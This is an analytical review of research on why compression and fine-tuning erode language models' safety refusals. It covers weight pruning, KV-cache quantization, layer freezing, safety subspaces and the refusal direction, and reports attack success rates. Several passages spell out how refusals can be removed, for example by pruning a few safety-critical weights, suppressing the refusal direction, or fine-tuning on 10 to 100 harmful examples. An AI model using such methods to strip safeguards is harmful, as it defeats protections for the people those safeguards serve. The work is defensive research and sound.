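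Springer and colleagues didn't test the law in their experiments, since they neither measured γ nor tracked the damage over training time. They did check the first condition, estimating the curvature from 100 safe replies in the BeaverTails dataset. The full Fisher matrix is too large to compute, so they treated each weight matrix separately and projected it onto 4,096 random directions. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, as the theory requires.

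They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and computed an overlap score for each result, which is essentially ΔᵀFΔ for the final weight change. A judge model graded replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the original Llama averaged 1.11. Full fine-tuning on three benign datasets raised that to between 1.38 and 1.77. The average reached 3.65 after training on bad medical advice, 3.82 after risky financial advice and 4.51 after openly harmful examples. The overlap score separated these three datasets from the benign ones. However, it did not clearly distinguish the benign datasets from a set of 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected for their resemblance to harmful data, even though training on this set raised Llama's average to 3.70.

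With LoRA, the score was not clearly related to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, so the curvature of the original model predicts harmfulness poorly. Two of the LoRA runs on benign data left Llama's average at 1.10, so fine-tuning doesn't always cause measurable damage.

The results for full fine-tuning suggest that damaging updates lie along sharply curved directions. The score uses only the final weights, so these results cannot show how the updates got there. Two updates could get the same score even if one moved toward changing refusals from the first step and the other drifted that way later.

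Guo and colleagues chose Alpaca examples for their low similarity to harmful data, but training on them still broke refusals. This gives some indirect support for drift, since it means refusals may break without a large early conflict with safety. But a gradient can differ from a harmful one and still overlap with the sensitive directions, so this test does not establish Springer and colleagues' second condition either.

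### Curvature before and after fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues measured how the curvature changes as a model gains and loses refusals. They computed gradients for each weight matrix in each layer, using refusals to 100 harmful requests and correct answers to 100 science questions from the SciQ test. They used these gradients to estimate one Fisher matrix for safety and another for science knowledge.

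Before any extra safety training, the largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the safety curvature and 27% of the science curvature, counting only the 64 largest eigenvalues. In the next-to-last layer, the shares were 72% and 22%. This supports the idea that safety depends on few directions, but science knowledge was also concentrated, though less so. One estimate of the number of important directions was 8 for safety and 11 for science.

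Extra safety training on about 10,000 examples then reduced the largest safety eigenvalue roughly 100-fold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the safety curvature continued to fall in the middle layers but rose in the last few. In the output matrix of the final layer's feed-forward block, it rose 11.2-fold, while the curvature for science knowledge rose 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning makes the late-layer connection between harmful requests and refusals fragile again.

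These measurements don't fit the simple formula well. If the curvature falls 100-fold, the same small change to the weights should reduce safety by about a hundredth as much. The model trained on 10,000 extra safety examples should therefore have been very robust, yet the extra training gave it little protection against fine-tuning on 100 benign examples. Perhaps the change in the weights was too large for the formula, which holds only near the starting point.

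Another difficulty is that the formula uses the curvature at the original weights, whereas the sharpening appeared after fine-tuning. The sharpening could make further training more dangerous, but it cannot have caused the damage from the first small steps.

Guo and colleagues' estimate of curvature may also have exaggerated both the flattening and the later sharpening. They used the gradient of one fixed refusal for each request, and that gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain of the refusal. If a model refuses with probability p, and a single number controls the log-odds of refusing, the exact Fisher value is p(1 − p), but this kind of estimate gives (1 − p)². When p rises from 90% to 99%, the exact value falls about 9-fold and the estimate falls 100-fold.

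The harmful requests used for the measurement came from the same set as the extra safety training, so the model was probably very certain in refusing them. Fine-tuning would reduce that certainty and raise the estimate again. But lost certainty cannot be the whole explanation, because it should raise the estimate in every layer, and the estimate fell in the middle layers.

Whether random rounding errors harm safety more than general ability depends on the total curvature for each. Guo and colleagues report the largest eigenvalues and how concentrated they are, which are more relevant to aimed changes. Their results therefore don't show whether refusals are unusually sensitive to random noise.

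### Weak signals and narrow margins

Rounding could damage refusals more easily if the model represents them with a weak signal. Xu and colleagues developed this explanation for quantizing the key-value cache, which affects activations, not weights.

They treat an activation as a vector h of d numbers and assume that rounding adds noise with the same variance, σ², to each one. The signal-to-noise ratio of the whole vector is its squared length divided by the total noise:

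SNR(full) = ‖h‖² ÷ dσ²

Suppose refusals depend only on the part of h that lies in r particular directions, and call that part h_S. Its ratio is

SNR(safety) = ‖h_S‖² ÷ rσ²

Dividing the second ratio by the first gives α, the average squared signal per safety direction divided by the average per direction in the whole vector. If α is 0.01, the signal-to-noise ratio in the safety directions is 1/100 of the average.

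For example, suppose the average squared signal is 1 per direction and the noise variance is 0.01. The whole vector then has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, so the typical error is a tenth the size of the signal. If the safety directions have an average squared signal of only 0.01, their ratio is 1, and the error is as large as the signal. Perplexity depends on the whole vector and might barely change, while refusals become unreliable.

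Under evenly spread noise, refusals are at risk because their signal is weak. The number of safety directions has no effect of its own. If those directions carry an average signal, α is 1 and they are no more vulnerable than the rest, whether there are 10 of them or 1,000. Xu and colleagues state this explicitly, and it agrees with the random-change formula for weights.

The theory was meant to explain cases such as Mistral-7B, which lost 15.2% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Xu and colleagues say that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the full representation, but they got that range by assuming an α between 0.01 and 0.001 to fit the observed gap. They did not measure α, so the idea that the safety signal is weak remains a hypothesis.

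Real rounding errors are also uneven, because outliers widen the grid steps for every value that shares the grid. If one channel stretches the range to 30, each of the 15 steps in a 4-bit grid is 2 wide. A channel whose values stay between −0.5 and 0.5 then rounds entirely to zero, which erases any refusal signal it carried.

Xu and colleagues also measured the error along the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. At one especially sensitive layer in each of two models, with the cache at 3 bits, this error was 7.50 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.91 in Mistral-7B, an 8.2-fold difference. Most of the difference came from the total error, which was larger in Qwen (131.7, against 29.2 in Mistral) because outliers had made its grid much coarser. The share of the error that fell along the refusal direction was less than twice as large in Qwen.

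Refusals may also fail abruptly because they depend on a threshold. Xu and colleagues model the decision to refuse as a score that must stay above zero, and call its distance from zero the margin, m. Noise with a standard deviation of s along the relevant direction reverses the decision with probability Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a margin of 2 and noise of 1, 2.3% of refusals are reversed. Doubling the noise raises this to 15.9%. If most refusals have similar margins, removing one more bit of precision can therefore have a much larger effect than removing the previous one.

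Noise that is equally likely to push the score up or down cannot explain the largest losses, because it can reverse at most half of the refusals, however strong it is. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals with a 3-bit cache but 91.8% with a 2-bit one, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% at 4 bits. In those cases, rounding must have pushed the replies consistently away from refusal or damaged the model more generally. Perplexity rose sharply in both models, which suggests that general damage was at least part of the cause.

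Rounding the weights also disturbs the activations, so a weak refusal signal could be a problem there too. But Xu and colleagues tested only the cache, and errors in the weights may be distributed differently.

### Training edits smaller than a grid step

Compression might instead undo safety training because safety training changed the weights so little. Suppose a weight was 0.101 before safety training and 0.104 afterward. If compression rounds weights to the nearest multiple of 0.02, both values become 0.10, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without safety training. The model's abilities from pretraining depend on much larger differences between weights, which survive rounding. If rounding erased the change to every weight, compression would remove the safety training and leave general ability mostly intact.

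Rounding doesn't erase every small edit, though. A weight that moves from 0.109 to 0.112 crosses the midpoint between the grid points 0.10 and 0.12. It rounds to 0.10 before the edit and 0.12 after it, so rounding turns an edit of 0.003 into one of 0.02. If the original weights are spread evenly between grid points, an edit of 0.003 crosses a midpoint 15% of the time. Rounding erases the other 85% of such edits, but the average change is still 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.003.

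This matters because safety training changes many weights together. Suppose it adds 0.003 to each of 1,000 weights, and a later calculation adds those weights up. The sum should rise by 3. After rounding, about 150 weights have moved by a full step and the rest are unchanged, so the expected rise is still 3, with a standard deviation of about 0.23 if the weights' positions on the grid are independent. Rounding therefore removes most of the individual changes but leaves their combined effect almost intact.

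Plain rounding mostly makes small edits noisier. The noise matters more when an edit is very small or involves few weights. If the weights were already on the grid before training, any edit smaller than half a step rounds back to its starting value and is lost. This arithmetic suggests that erasure alone is unlikely to remove all of a model's safety training at 4 bits, which fits the modest losses in many of the 4-bit models tested so far. Unlearned models allow a more direct test, because comparing them with a copy from before the unlearning shows what the edits changed.

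### Does rounding act like random noise?

If rounding errors were effectively random, adding random numbers to the weights should have a similar effect. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They labelled the replies separately with HarmBench's own classifier, the moderation model Llama Guard 3, and a search for refusal phrases. In the table, σ sets the strength of the weight noise, and the activation noise is 8% of the activations' standard deviation. The last three columns give the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

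| Change to the model | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0 | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 | 10.4 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 16.3 |
| Weight noise, σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 21.7 |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 20.8 | 16.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 |
| Activation noise, 8% | 12.3 | 20.3 | 19.3 | 23.7 |
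| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 25.7 | 37.0 | 41.3 |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the ASR more than weight noise of σ = 1 or 1.5 did on all three measures, but increased perplexity less. Weaker noise should do less damage to both refusals and text prediction, so noise weak enough to match the 4-bit model's perplexity would presumably have left the ASR even lower than σ = 1 did. Rounding therefore did an unusual amount of harm to Llama's refusals relative to its effect on ordinary text. At σ = 2, the ASR was higher than with rounding on two of the three measures, but perplexity had more than doubled.

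The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The reported rates are consistent with a test of 300 requests, so the gap of 6 to 7 points between rounding and noise of σ = 1 would be about 20 replies, or roughly two standard errors. The three measures label replies to the same requests, so they don't confirm the gap independently. Liu and colleagues also don't explain the units of σ or match the norm of the noise to that of the rounding error, so the comparison can't show whether rounding does more damage than random noise of the same norm.

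Where the noise was added also mattered. Activation noise of 8% produced a higher attack success rate (ASR) than weight noise of σ = 1.5 on all three measures, with lower perplexity. At 8%, the squared signal is on average more than 150 times the squared noise, yet the ASR rose by about 10 points. Either a weak refusal signal or small errors that accumulate from layer to layer would explain this.

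In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, by contrast, rounding the weights to 4 bits did not increase the ASR on any of the three measures, while weight noise of σ = 1 raised it slightly on two. The model's original ASR was between 30% and 33%, but having fewer refusals to lose does not seem to explain this result. After Liu and colleagues lowered its ASR to around 10% with extra safety training, the 4-bit version still had a lower ASR than the version with σ = 1 noise on all three measures. Rounding thus seems more harmful to refusals than random noise in Llama-3-8B but not in Qwen2-7B.

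The choice of quantization method might account for results like Llama's. Methods such as GPTQ keep Δ away from the directions with high curvature for their calibration text. This may push more of the error into directions that matter only for refusals. Perplexity would then stay low while the model refused fewer harmful requests. Researchers could test this by comparing a calibrated quantizer with random noise of the same norm in each layer, and then repeating the calibration with harmful requests and refusals in the sample.

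## Do both damage the same weights and layers?

If a model's refusals depend on a small set of weights, compression and fine-tuning might both break them by changing those weights. Experiments support the claim that removing a few weights destroys refusals. Researchers have barely tested whether compression or fine-tuning does its damage in those same weights, and layer-by-layer results suggest that the damage often happens elsewhere. The idea also implies that protecting those weights keeps the model safe. In experiments, this didn't work for fine-tuning unless the training was very light, although protecting two layers rescued one compressed model.

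### Removing a few weights

The best-known evidence comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They studied the chat versions of Llama-2, which are now several generations old. They gave each weight w an importance score for a set of replies:

importance = average of |w × ∂L/∂w|

The loss L is the negative log-probability of a reply, so the score estimates how much L would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Wei and colleagues scored each weight twice, once on the model's own refusals of 420 harmful requests and once on ordinary Alpaca conversations.

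A weight with a high safety score may also matter for other tasks, since refusing a request requires understanding it. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores destroyed refusals, but average accuracy on six language tests fell from 58% to about 35%, no better than guessing. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for weights that ranked in the top 5% or so for safety but not in the top 5% or so for ordinary conversation. Removing weights chosen this way, fewer than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate (ASR) from zero to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 50%.

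Guessing would score about 38% on these tests, so a fall from 58% to 50% is not negligible. A second method separated the two abilities more cleanly. Wei and colleagues split each weight matrix into directions ranked by their effect on the output. They then removed the six most important for refusals, except where these overlapped with the 96 most important for ordinary conversation. The ASR rose to 71% and accuracy stayed at 58%.

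Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, found something similar by removing whole neurons and channels. They scored each unit by multiplying how much its activation varied across a dataset by the squared size of the weights applied to it. About 1.3% of the units in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct mattered far more for safety than for utility. Without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), removing these units raised the ASR from 18% to 84% in Llama-2 and from 29% to 93% in Llama-3. Average accuracy fell by only 1 to 4 points.

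Unlike ordinary compression, both experiments looked for the weights whose removal would most damage refusals. Li and Kim also removed the 14.8% of Llama-2's units that mattered least for safety and utility combined, and the attack success rate rose only from 18% to 19%. This pruning removed more than ten times as many units but did far less harm because it spared the important ones.

Pruning programs and AWQ normally measure a weight's importance on ordinary text, so they don't specifically protect weights that matter mainly for refusals. Compression could damage those weights as a result, but neither paper tested whether this happens.

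### Freezing weights during fine-tuning

If fine-tuning breaks refusals only by changing the safety-critical weights, freezing those weights should prevent the damage. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores in Llama-2-7B-Chat and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary Alpaca examples. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
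|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing two thirds of the weights cut the attack success rate by more than half after training on 10 examples, but only from 94% to 89% after training on 100. The test used 100 harmful requests, so the smaller drop is a difference of five replies and could be chance. Even the drop at 10 examples might come from training fewer weights rather than from which ones were frozen, since the table doesn't include a test with randomly chosen weights frozen.

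Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. This is plausible because the unfrozen third of the model still has about two billion weights. The frozen weights may also have worked as before while changes elsewhere altered their inputs or outweighed their effect. Either way, fine-tuning can break refusals without changing the weights that matter most for them, though it may still change those weights when they aren't frozen.

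Li and Kim draw a more hopeful conclusion from their own freezing experiments. They froze the safety-critical units together with some or all of the "complex" units, which matter for both safety and utility. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of the replies to HEx-PHI requests, and the table shows the percentage that received the worst grade.

| Model and data | Before | Nothing frozen | Safety-critical and top 6% of complex | Safety-critical and all complex |
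|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 0.3 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 3.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.2 | 23.6 |

Freezing reduced the damage in every case but never prevented it. The best results required freezing both the safety-critical and the complex units, which together make up about 72% of Llama-2. With both frozen, fine-tuning on Alpaca still caused about a quarter of the usual rise in harmful replies in Llama-2 and almost four fifths of it in Llama-3.

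The two papers differ in what they froze and how they scored it, but the strength of the fine-tuning probably matters more. Both tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and counted replies without refusal phrases. With nothing frozen, Wei and colleagues got an ASR of 94% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, while Li and Kim got only 5.3% in their Alpaca run, so Li and Kim were protecting the model against a much milder loss. In both papers, freezing helps when fine-tuning does limited damage.

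Li and Kim doubled the number of training passes for the frozen models, so these learned the new task at least as well as the others. They also compared their method with LoRA and two similar techniques to check that the benefit didn't come just from training fewer weights. All three techniques were less safe than full fine-tuning. This is a weak control, because Guo and colleagues found LoRA much safer than full fine-tuning on similar data. Freezing the same number of other units would have been a better control.

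Li and Kim also rescored Llama-2's units after fine-tuning on Dolly, and more than half of the safety-critical units had become complex units. This suggests that fine-tuning affects them, but the scores depend on activations, which can change when weights in earlier layers change. So the result doesn't show that the units' own weights changed, or that these units caused refusals to fail.

### Freezing whole layers

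*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a group of adjacent middle layers as crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from ordinary ones. It proposes freezing these layers during fine-tuning.

The exact layers identified as important for safety depend on the test. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) scaled the weights of one layer at a time and found that Llama-3's refusals were most sensitive to changes in the 13th layer. *Panacea* (2025) compares several studies and concludes that most place the safety of Llama-2-7B in its early and middle layers. One of those studies found that disabling the first 10 layers almost eliminated the model's safety. That is weak evidence for a special safety region, because a model without its first 10 layers would presumably fail at most other tasks too.

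The strongest test of freezing layers is in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on up to 100 harmful examples, then used activation patching to locate the damage. This involves running the original and damaged models on the same text and replacing one layer's activations in the damaged model with those from the original. If refusals return, the changed weights in later layers are not enough on their own to stop the model refusing.

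In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals returned once Lee and colleagues restored the activations around layers 15 to 17, counting from zero. When they froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the fine-tuning, the model still refused only 0% to 1% of AdvBench requests, compared with 92% to 96% originally, so the damage can also happen outside those layers. The other five models refused at most 4% with their own sensitive layers frozen.

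When Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17, the damage moved to later layers, and refusals no longer returned until they patched layer 27 or 28. As they froze more layers, the total weight change shrank to 55% of what it was with no layers frozen, but the average change per trainable matrix grew by up to 57%. Training only the four lowest layers also reduced refusals to 32% or less in all six models, so fine-tuning can still weaken refusals when any band of middle layers is protected.

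They also froze the exact bands of layers identified in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, on the same four models. With those layers frozen, the models refused 0% to 19% of requests after training on 100 harmful examples, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked about as well. That paper's own tests had used ordinary instructions or data designed to plant a hidden trigger, so they did not show that freezing the band protects a model against openly harmful data.

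Freezing did make the replies less harmful. The moderation model Llama Guard rated fewer replies unsafe from all six models, most clearly from OLMo-2-13B, where the unsafe share fell from around 90% to between 23% and 63%. Across the six models, the share of replies that were neither refusals nor unsafe rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these replies contained a legal or ethical warning.

Freezing also preserved refusals when the training data contained only a few harmful examples. Llama-3.1-8B still refused after training on 10 harmful examples but not after 25. When 5% of a 100-example dataset was harmful, it refused 74% to 92% of requests and still learned its intended task. At 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing could therefore help a company whose customers include a few harmful examples by accident, but it wouldn't stop someone who chooses how many to include.

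### Are safety directions separate from useful ones?

Instead of freezing weights, a defender could let fine-tuning finish and then remove the harmful part of the weight change. This works only if that part lies in different directions from the useful part. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this condition on five Llama and Qwen models.

Ponkshe and colleagues subtracted each base model's weights from those of its post-trained version and split the difference into directions, ranked by size. Some defenses treat the largest as safety directions. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on math problems and, separately, on harmful replies. If the largest directions were specific to safety, they should have contained more of the harmful update than of the math update. They contained about the same share of both, and no more than randomly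 chosen directions did. Changes along the largest directions had stronger effects than equally large random changes, but on math accuracy as well as on harmfulness.

In another test, they trained a model on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful replies. Removing the supposed safety directions from the resulting update reduced both harmfulness and math accuracy. Compared with removing random directions, this made accuracy fall faster, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. A defender using this method would therefore lose more of the useful training for no extra safety.

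Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped. The harmful fine-tuning update overlapped more with the math update than with the post-training one, although it should have had a lot in common with the post-training update because harmful fine-tuning partly undoes safety training. Results were similar for models they had trained only on safe replies.

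These findings don't contradict those of Wei and colleagues, who removed directions from the model itself rather than from a fine-tuning update. They also chose directions by their effect on refusals, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues chose those in which post-training had moved the weights furthest, which may have little to do with safety. Springer and colleagues' curvature-based score did separate openly harmful updates from benign ones after full fine-tuning, but no single set of directions has yet worked for every purpose.

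Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar pattern in activations: harmful and ordinary prompts produced activations along overlapping directions. But overlap among the main directions doesn't rule out a smaller difference that a classifier can use. Cao and colleagues could separate harmful from harmless requests with a linear classifier in all 138 fine-tuned models they tested.

### Which layers are sensitive to compression?

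A weight can matter a lot for pruning and very little for rounding. For example, one weight might be 0.5, with a loss slope of 0.2, and another 0.02, with a loss slope of 2. Removing the first would change the loss by about 0.1, and removing the second by about 0.04, so the first matters more for pruning. If rounding moves each weight by 0.01, the loss changes by about 0.002 for the first and 0.02 for the second, so the second matters ten times as much for rounding.

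Liu and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind between layers. They added random noise to one layer at a time, or quantized one layer at a time, and measured how much the safety loss rose. Two pruning scores, including the one Wei and colleagues had used, ranked the layers differently from these measurements. A list of safety-critical weights based on pruning may therefore be a poor guide to where quantization damages safety.

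The choice of layers also affected how well extra safety training worked. Liu and colleagues gave a model a little of this training in selected layers only. Training the layers most sensitive to noise and quantization gave the lowest attack success rate, or close to it, in every test. Training layers chosen by pruning scores worked well against weight noise but less well against some other changes.

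Xu and colleagues measured each layer's sensitivity in 11 models by rounding one layer's key-value cache to 3 bits and leaving the others at 16. The table's second and third columns describe rounding the whole cache, and the last three come from the layer-by-layer scan. Layer numbers start at zero.

| Model | Bits | Refusals lost, whole cache | Most sensitive layer | Refusals lost, that layer alone | Layers losing over 10% |
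|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | 0 | 68.8% | 8 of 28 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | 3 | 34.2% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 51.6% | 1 | 33.3% | 5 of 30 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8% | 12 | 19.6% | 9 of 32 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 19.9% | 31 | 23.5% | 33 of 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58.1% | 3 | 19.6% | 3 of 32 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | 46.2% | 14 | 8.3% | 0 of 40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% | 1 | 5.4% | 0 of 42 |

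The scan used a coarser rounding method than the whole-cache tests, which is how rounding a single layer of Yi-1.5-9B could remove more refusals than rounding the entire cache. The percentages are mainly useful for comparing layers within the scan. The scan found no common safety layer. The most sensitive layer is at the start of Qwen2.5-7B, in the middle of Phi-3.5-mini and about two thirds of the way through Yi-1.5-9B. In Yi-1.5-9B, most other layers are sensitive too.

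A layer may be sensitive because rounding causes a large error there, even if the model doesn't decide to refuse in that layer. An error in an early layer can also affect every layer after it. This probably explains what happened in Qwen2.5-7B, where the damage went far beyond refusals. With its cache at 6 bits, its score on a test of following ordinary instructions fell from 69.5% to 16.8%.

Xu and colleagues sort the failures into three types according to why rounding harms refusals. In the first type, outliers make the rounding grid too coarse for the ordinary channels that carry the refusal signal, so giving each channel its own grid should help. Doing this prevented all the losses in Gemma-2-9B's most sensitive layer. In the second type, the outlier channels themselves carry the signal, and finer grids can't help much. None of the 11 models was a pure example of the second type, because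 separate grids prevented at least half of the losses in every model's most sensitive layer.

In the third type, sensitivity is spread over so many layers that repairing one achieves little. Mixtral-8x7B and Yi-1.5-9B fit this well, because over half of their layers lost more than 10% of refusals. Xu and colleagues also include Llama-3.1-8B, because somewhat finer grids increased its losses by 46% in one test. But only three of its 32 layers lost more than 10%, so the increase seems likely to have some other explanation.

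### Comparing the two in one model

Researchers have examined Llama-3.1-8B after cache rounding and after both harmful and benign fine-tuning. Its layers run from 0 to 31.

| Change to the model | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit cache | Round one layer at a time | Most refusals lost at layer 3 | Xu and colleagues |
| LoRA on harmful data | Restore one layer's original activations | Refusals return around layers 15 to 17 | Lee and colleagues |
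| Full fine-tuning on 100 benign examples | Restore them only where the reply begins | Recovery grows up to the last layer | Guo and colleagues |

The results suggest that cache rounding does its worst damage in early layers, while benign fine-tuning involves late layers, where Guo and colleagues also saw the safety curvature rise. But the comparison is loose because the rounding test measures where a new error does the most harm, while patching measures the depth at which existing damage can still be undone. Quantizing the weights might also affect different layers from quantizing the cache.

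Guo and colleagues call the last layer the dominant cause of the lost refusals because patching it restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. But patching the last layer would almost certainly have this effect wherever the damage arose. Only a normalization step and the output matrix come after that layer, so copying in the original model's activations there nearly reproduces its prediction.

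The weaker recovery from earlier patches is more informative because it suggests that changes in later layers still do harm, though some of the damage may come from the rest of the prompt, which Guo and colleagues did not patch. Applying the same patching test to a fine-tuned copy and a quantized copy of one model would largely settle whether the two methods damage the same layers.

Xu and colleagues kept the first two layers of Qwen2.5-7B's cache at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. This cut the share of refusals lost from 90.3% to 1.9%. Protecting two other layers, chosen by how much attention they received, left it at 88.9%, so which layers were protected clearly mattered. Protecting the first two layers was much less effective in Mistral-7B, where losses fell from 15.2% to 10.4%, and in Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits, where they fell from 92% to 79%.

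Protecting a few layers can be effective against rounding because the errors in the other layers don't change to compensate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the other layers are rounded in roughly the same way whether or not the first two are protected. Fine-tuning, however, keeps adjusting every unfrozen weight until the target replies become likely. So when Lee and colleagues froze one group of layers, training still produced those replies by changing the others.

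## What happens to the refusal itself?

To refuse, a model must distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one in its activations, turn that difference into a higher probability for refusal words than compliant ones when the reply begins, and continue the reply from that opening. Fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the distinction almost intact but weakens its effect on the reply. Quantization may do the same, though there is less evidence for this. Even in models that lose most of their refusals, quantization barely changes the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests.

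### The refusal direction

To find the refusal direction, researchers average a model's activations over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, at one layer and one token position, and subtract:

refusal direction = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) argues that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Suppressing this direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct cut the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and hardly affected the model's prediction of ordinary text. Fine-tuning on harmful data lowered the score about as much. Strengthening the direction makes a model refuse harmless requests.

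Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each set of requests that a model should decline, so the direction depends on the requests as well as the model. It also depends on the token position. Chat software wraps every request in a fixed template of marker tokens, and the model computes the first word of its reply at the last marker.

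Cao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the end of the chat template, just before the reply. At each position, they trained linear classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests, then tested them on harmless requests written to look harmful. The classifiers labeled 1% to 6% of these as harmful at the end of the request, compared with 47% to 83% at the end of the template. Chat models tend to refuse such requests by mistake, so the activations just before the reply seem to reflect the model's inclination to refuse, while those at the end of the request seem to correspond more closely to actual harm. However, the classifiers at the end of the request caught only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, compared with 97% to 99% for those just before the reply.

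### Harm remains recognizable after benign fine-tuning

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, mostly with LoRA and 1,600 examples per run. In 84 of the 138 resulting models, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Almost all of these increases came from training on general or coding instructions. Training on math problems or medical exam questions caused no such increase, except for math in OLMo-2-13B.

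The researchers then applied the original models' classifiers, unchanged, to the fine-tuned models. This tests whether the activations still contain the information in the same form, whereas a newly trained classifier could show only that they contain it somewhere. They measured separation by dividing the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests by the spread of the scores. The table gives the median separation as a share of its value in the original model.

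| Position and test | Models that kept their refusals | Models with weakened refusals |
|---|---|---|
| End of request, original classifier | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Just before the reply, original classifier | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Just before the reply, retrained classifier | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Just before the reply, original refusal direction | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Just before the reply, classifier for request length | 0.72 | 0.58 |

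At the end of the request, every model kept at least 97% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the reply, models with weakened refusals had lost most of it. Any fine-tuning changes the activations at this position, so some loss is normal. But the loss for harmfulness followed the loss of refusals much more closely than did the loss for request length, which serves as a control because it is unrelated to harm.

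Harmful requests moved toward the harmless ones, which stayed where they were. In the models with weakened refusals, the gap between the averages shrank to 53% of its original size and the spread grew by 30%, which together would reduce the separation to about 41% of what it was. A classifier with the original threshold missed 39% of the harmful requests. A lower threshold would work, because nearly all harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones. If the model's own decision works like a fixed threshold, the model can stop refusing many harmful requests even though it still distinguishes them from harmless ones.

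On a scale where harmless requests to the original Llama-3.1-8B average 0 and harmful ones average 1, a test request asking how to rob a bank scored 1.02 just before the reply. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the score fell to 0.52 and the model began to give a plan. After fine-tuning on math problems, the score was 1.01 and the model refused. Across the models with weakened refusals, the harmful requests they answered scored 0.39 just before the reply, and those they still refused scored 0.62. When measured at the end of the request, the answered ones still scored 0.95.

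The shift also came early. After 25 of 200 training steps, the separation just before the reply had fallen to 50%, close to its final 45%, but compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This would make sense if the model's representation of a request has to shift some distance before the model answers it.

These results are only correlations, because Cao and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether refusals returned. A model may not use the same information as a classifier. Recognition was also weaker on requests from unfamiliar sources, where models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the reply.

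### Compliance outweighs refusal

Guo and colleagues examined how the same step affects the model's choice of words. They compared a Llama model that had received 10,000 extra safety examples with a copy fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, using a technique called the logit lens. It takes the activations after one layer and applies the model's final output step to them directly, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This gives every possible next word a score, and the researchers calculated

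margin = highest refusal-word score − highest compliance-word score

In the original model, the refusal score rose through the late layers and overtook the compliance score. In the fine-tuned copy, the refusal signal remained and its score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and further, so the average margin of refusal over compliance never became positive.

Because this test used only harmful requests, it can't show that the requests' harmfulness caused the refusal score to rise. The same words might also score higher on harmless requests. Cao and colleagues compared both kinds of request, so their results help here. Guo and colleagues also ran their patching test in reverse. Copying the fine-tuned model's final-layer activations into the original model reversed the original's preference for refusing. This is as predictable as their other result for that layer.

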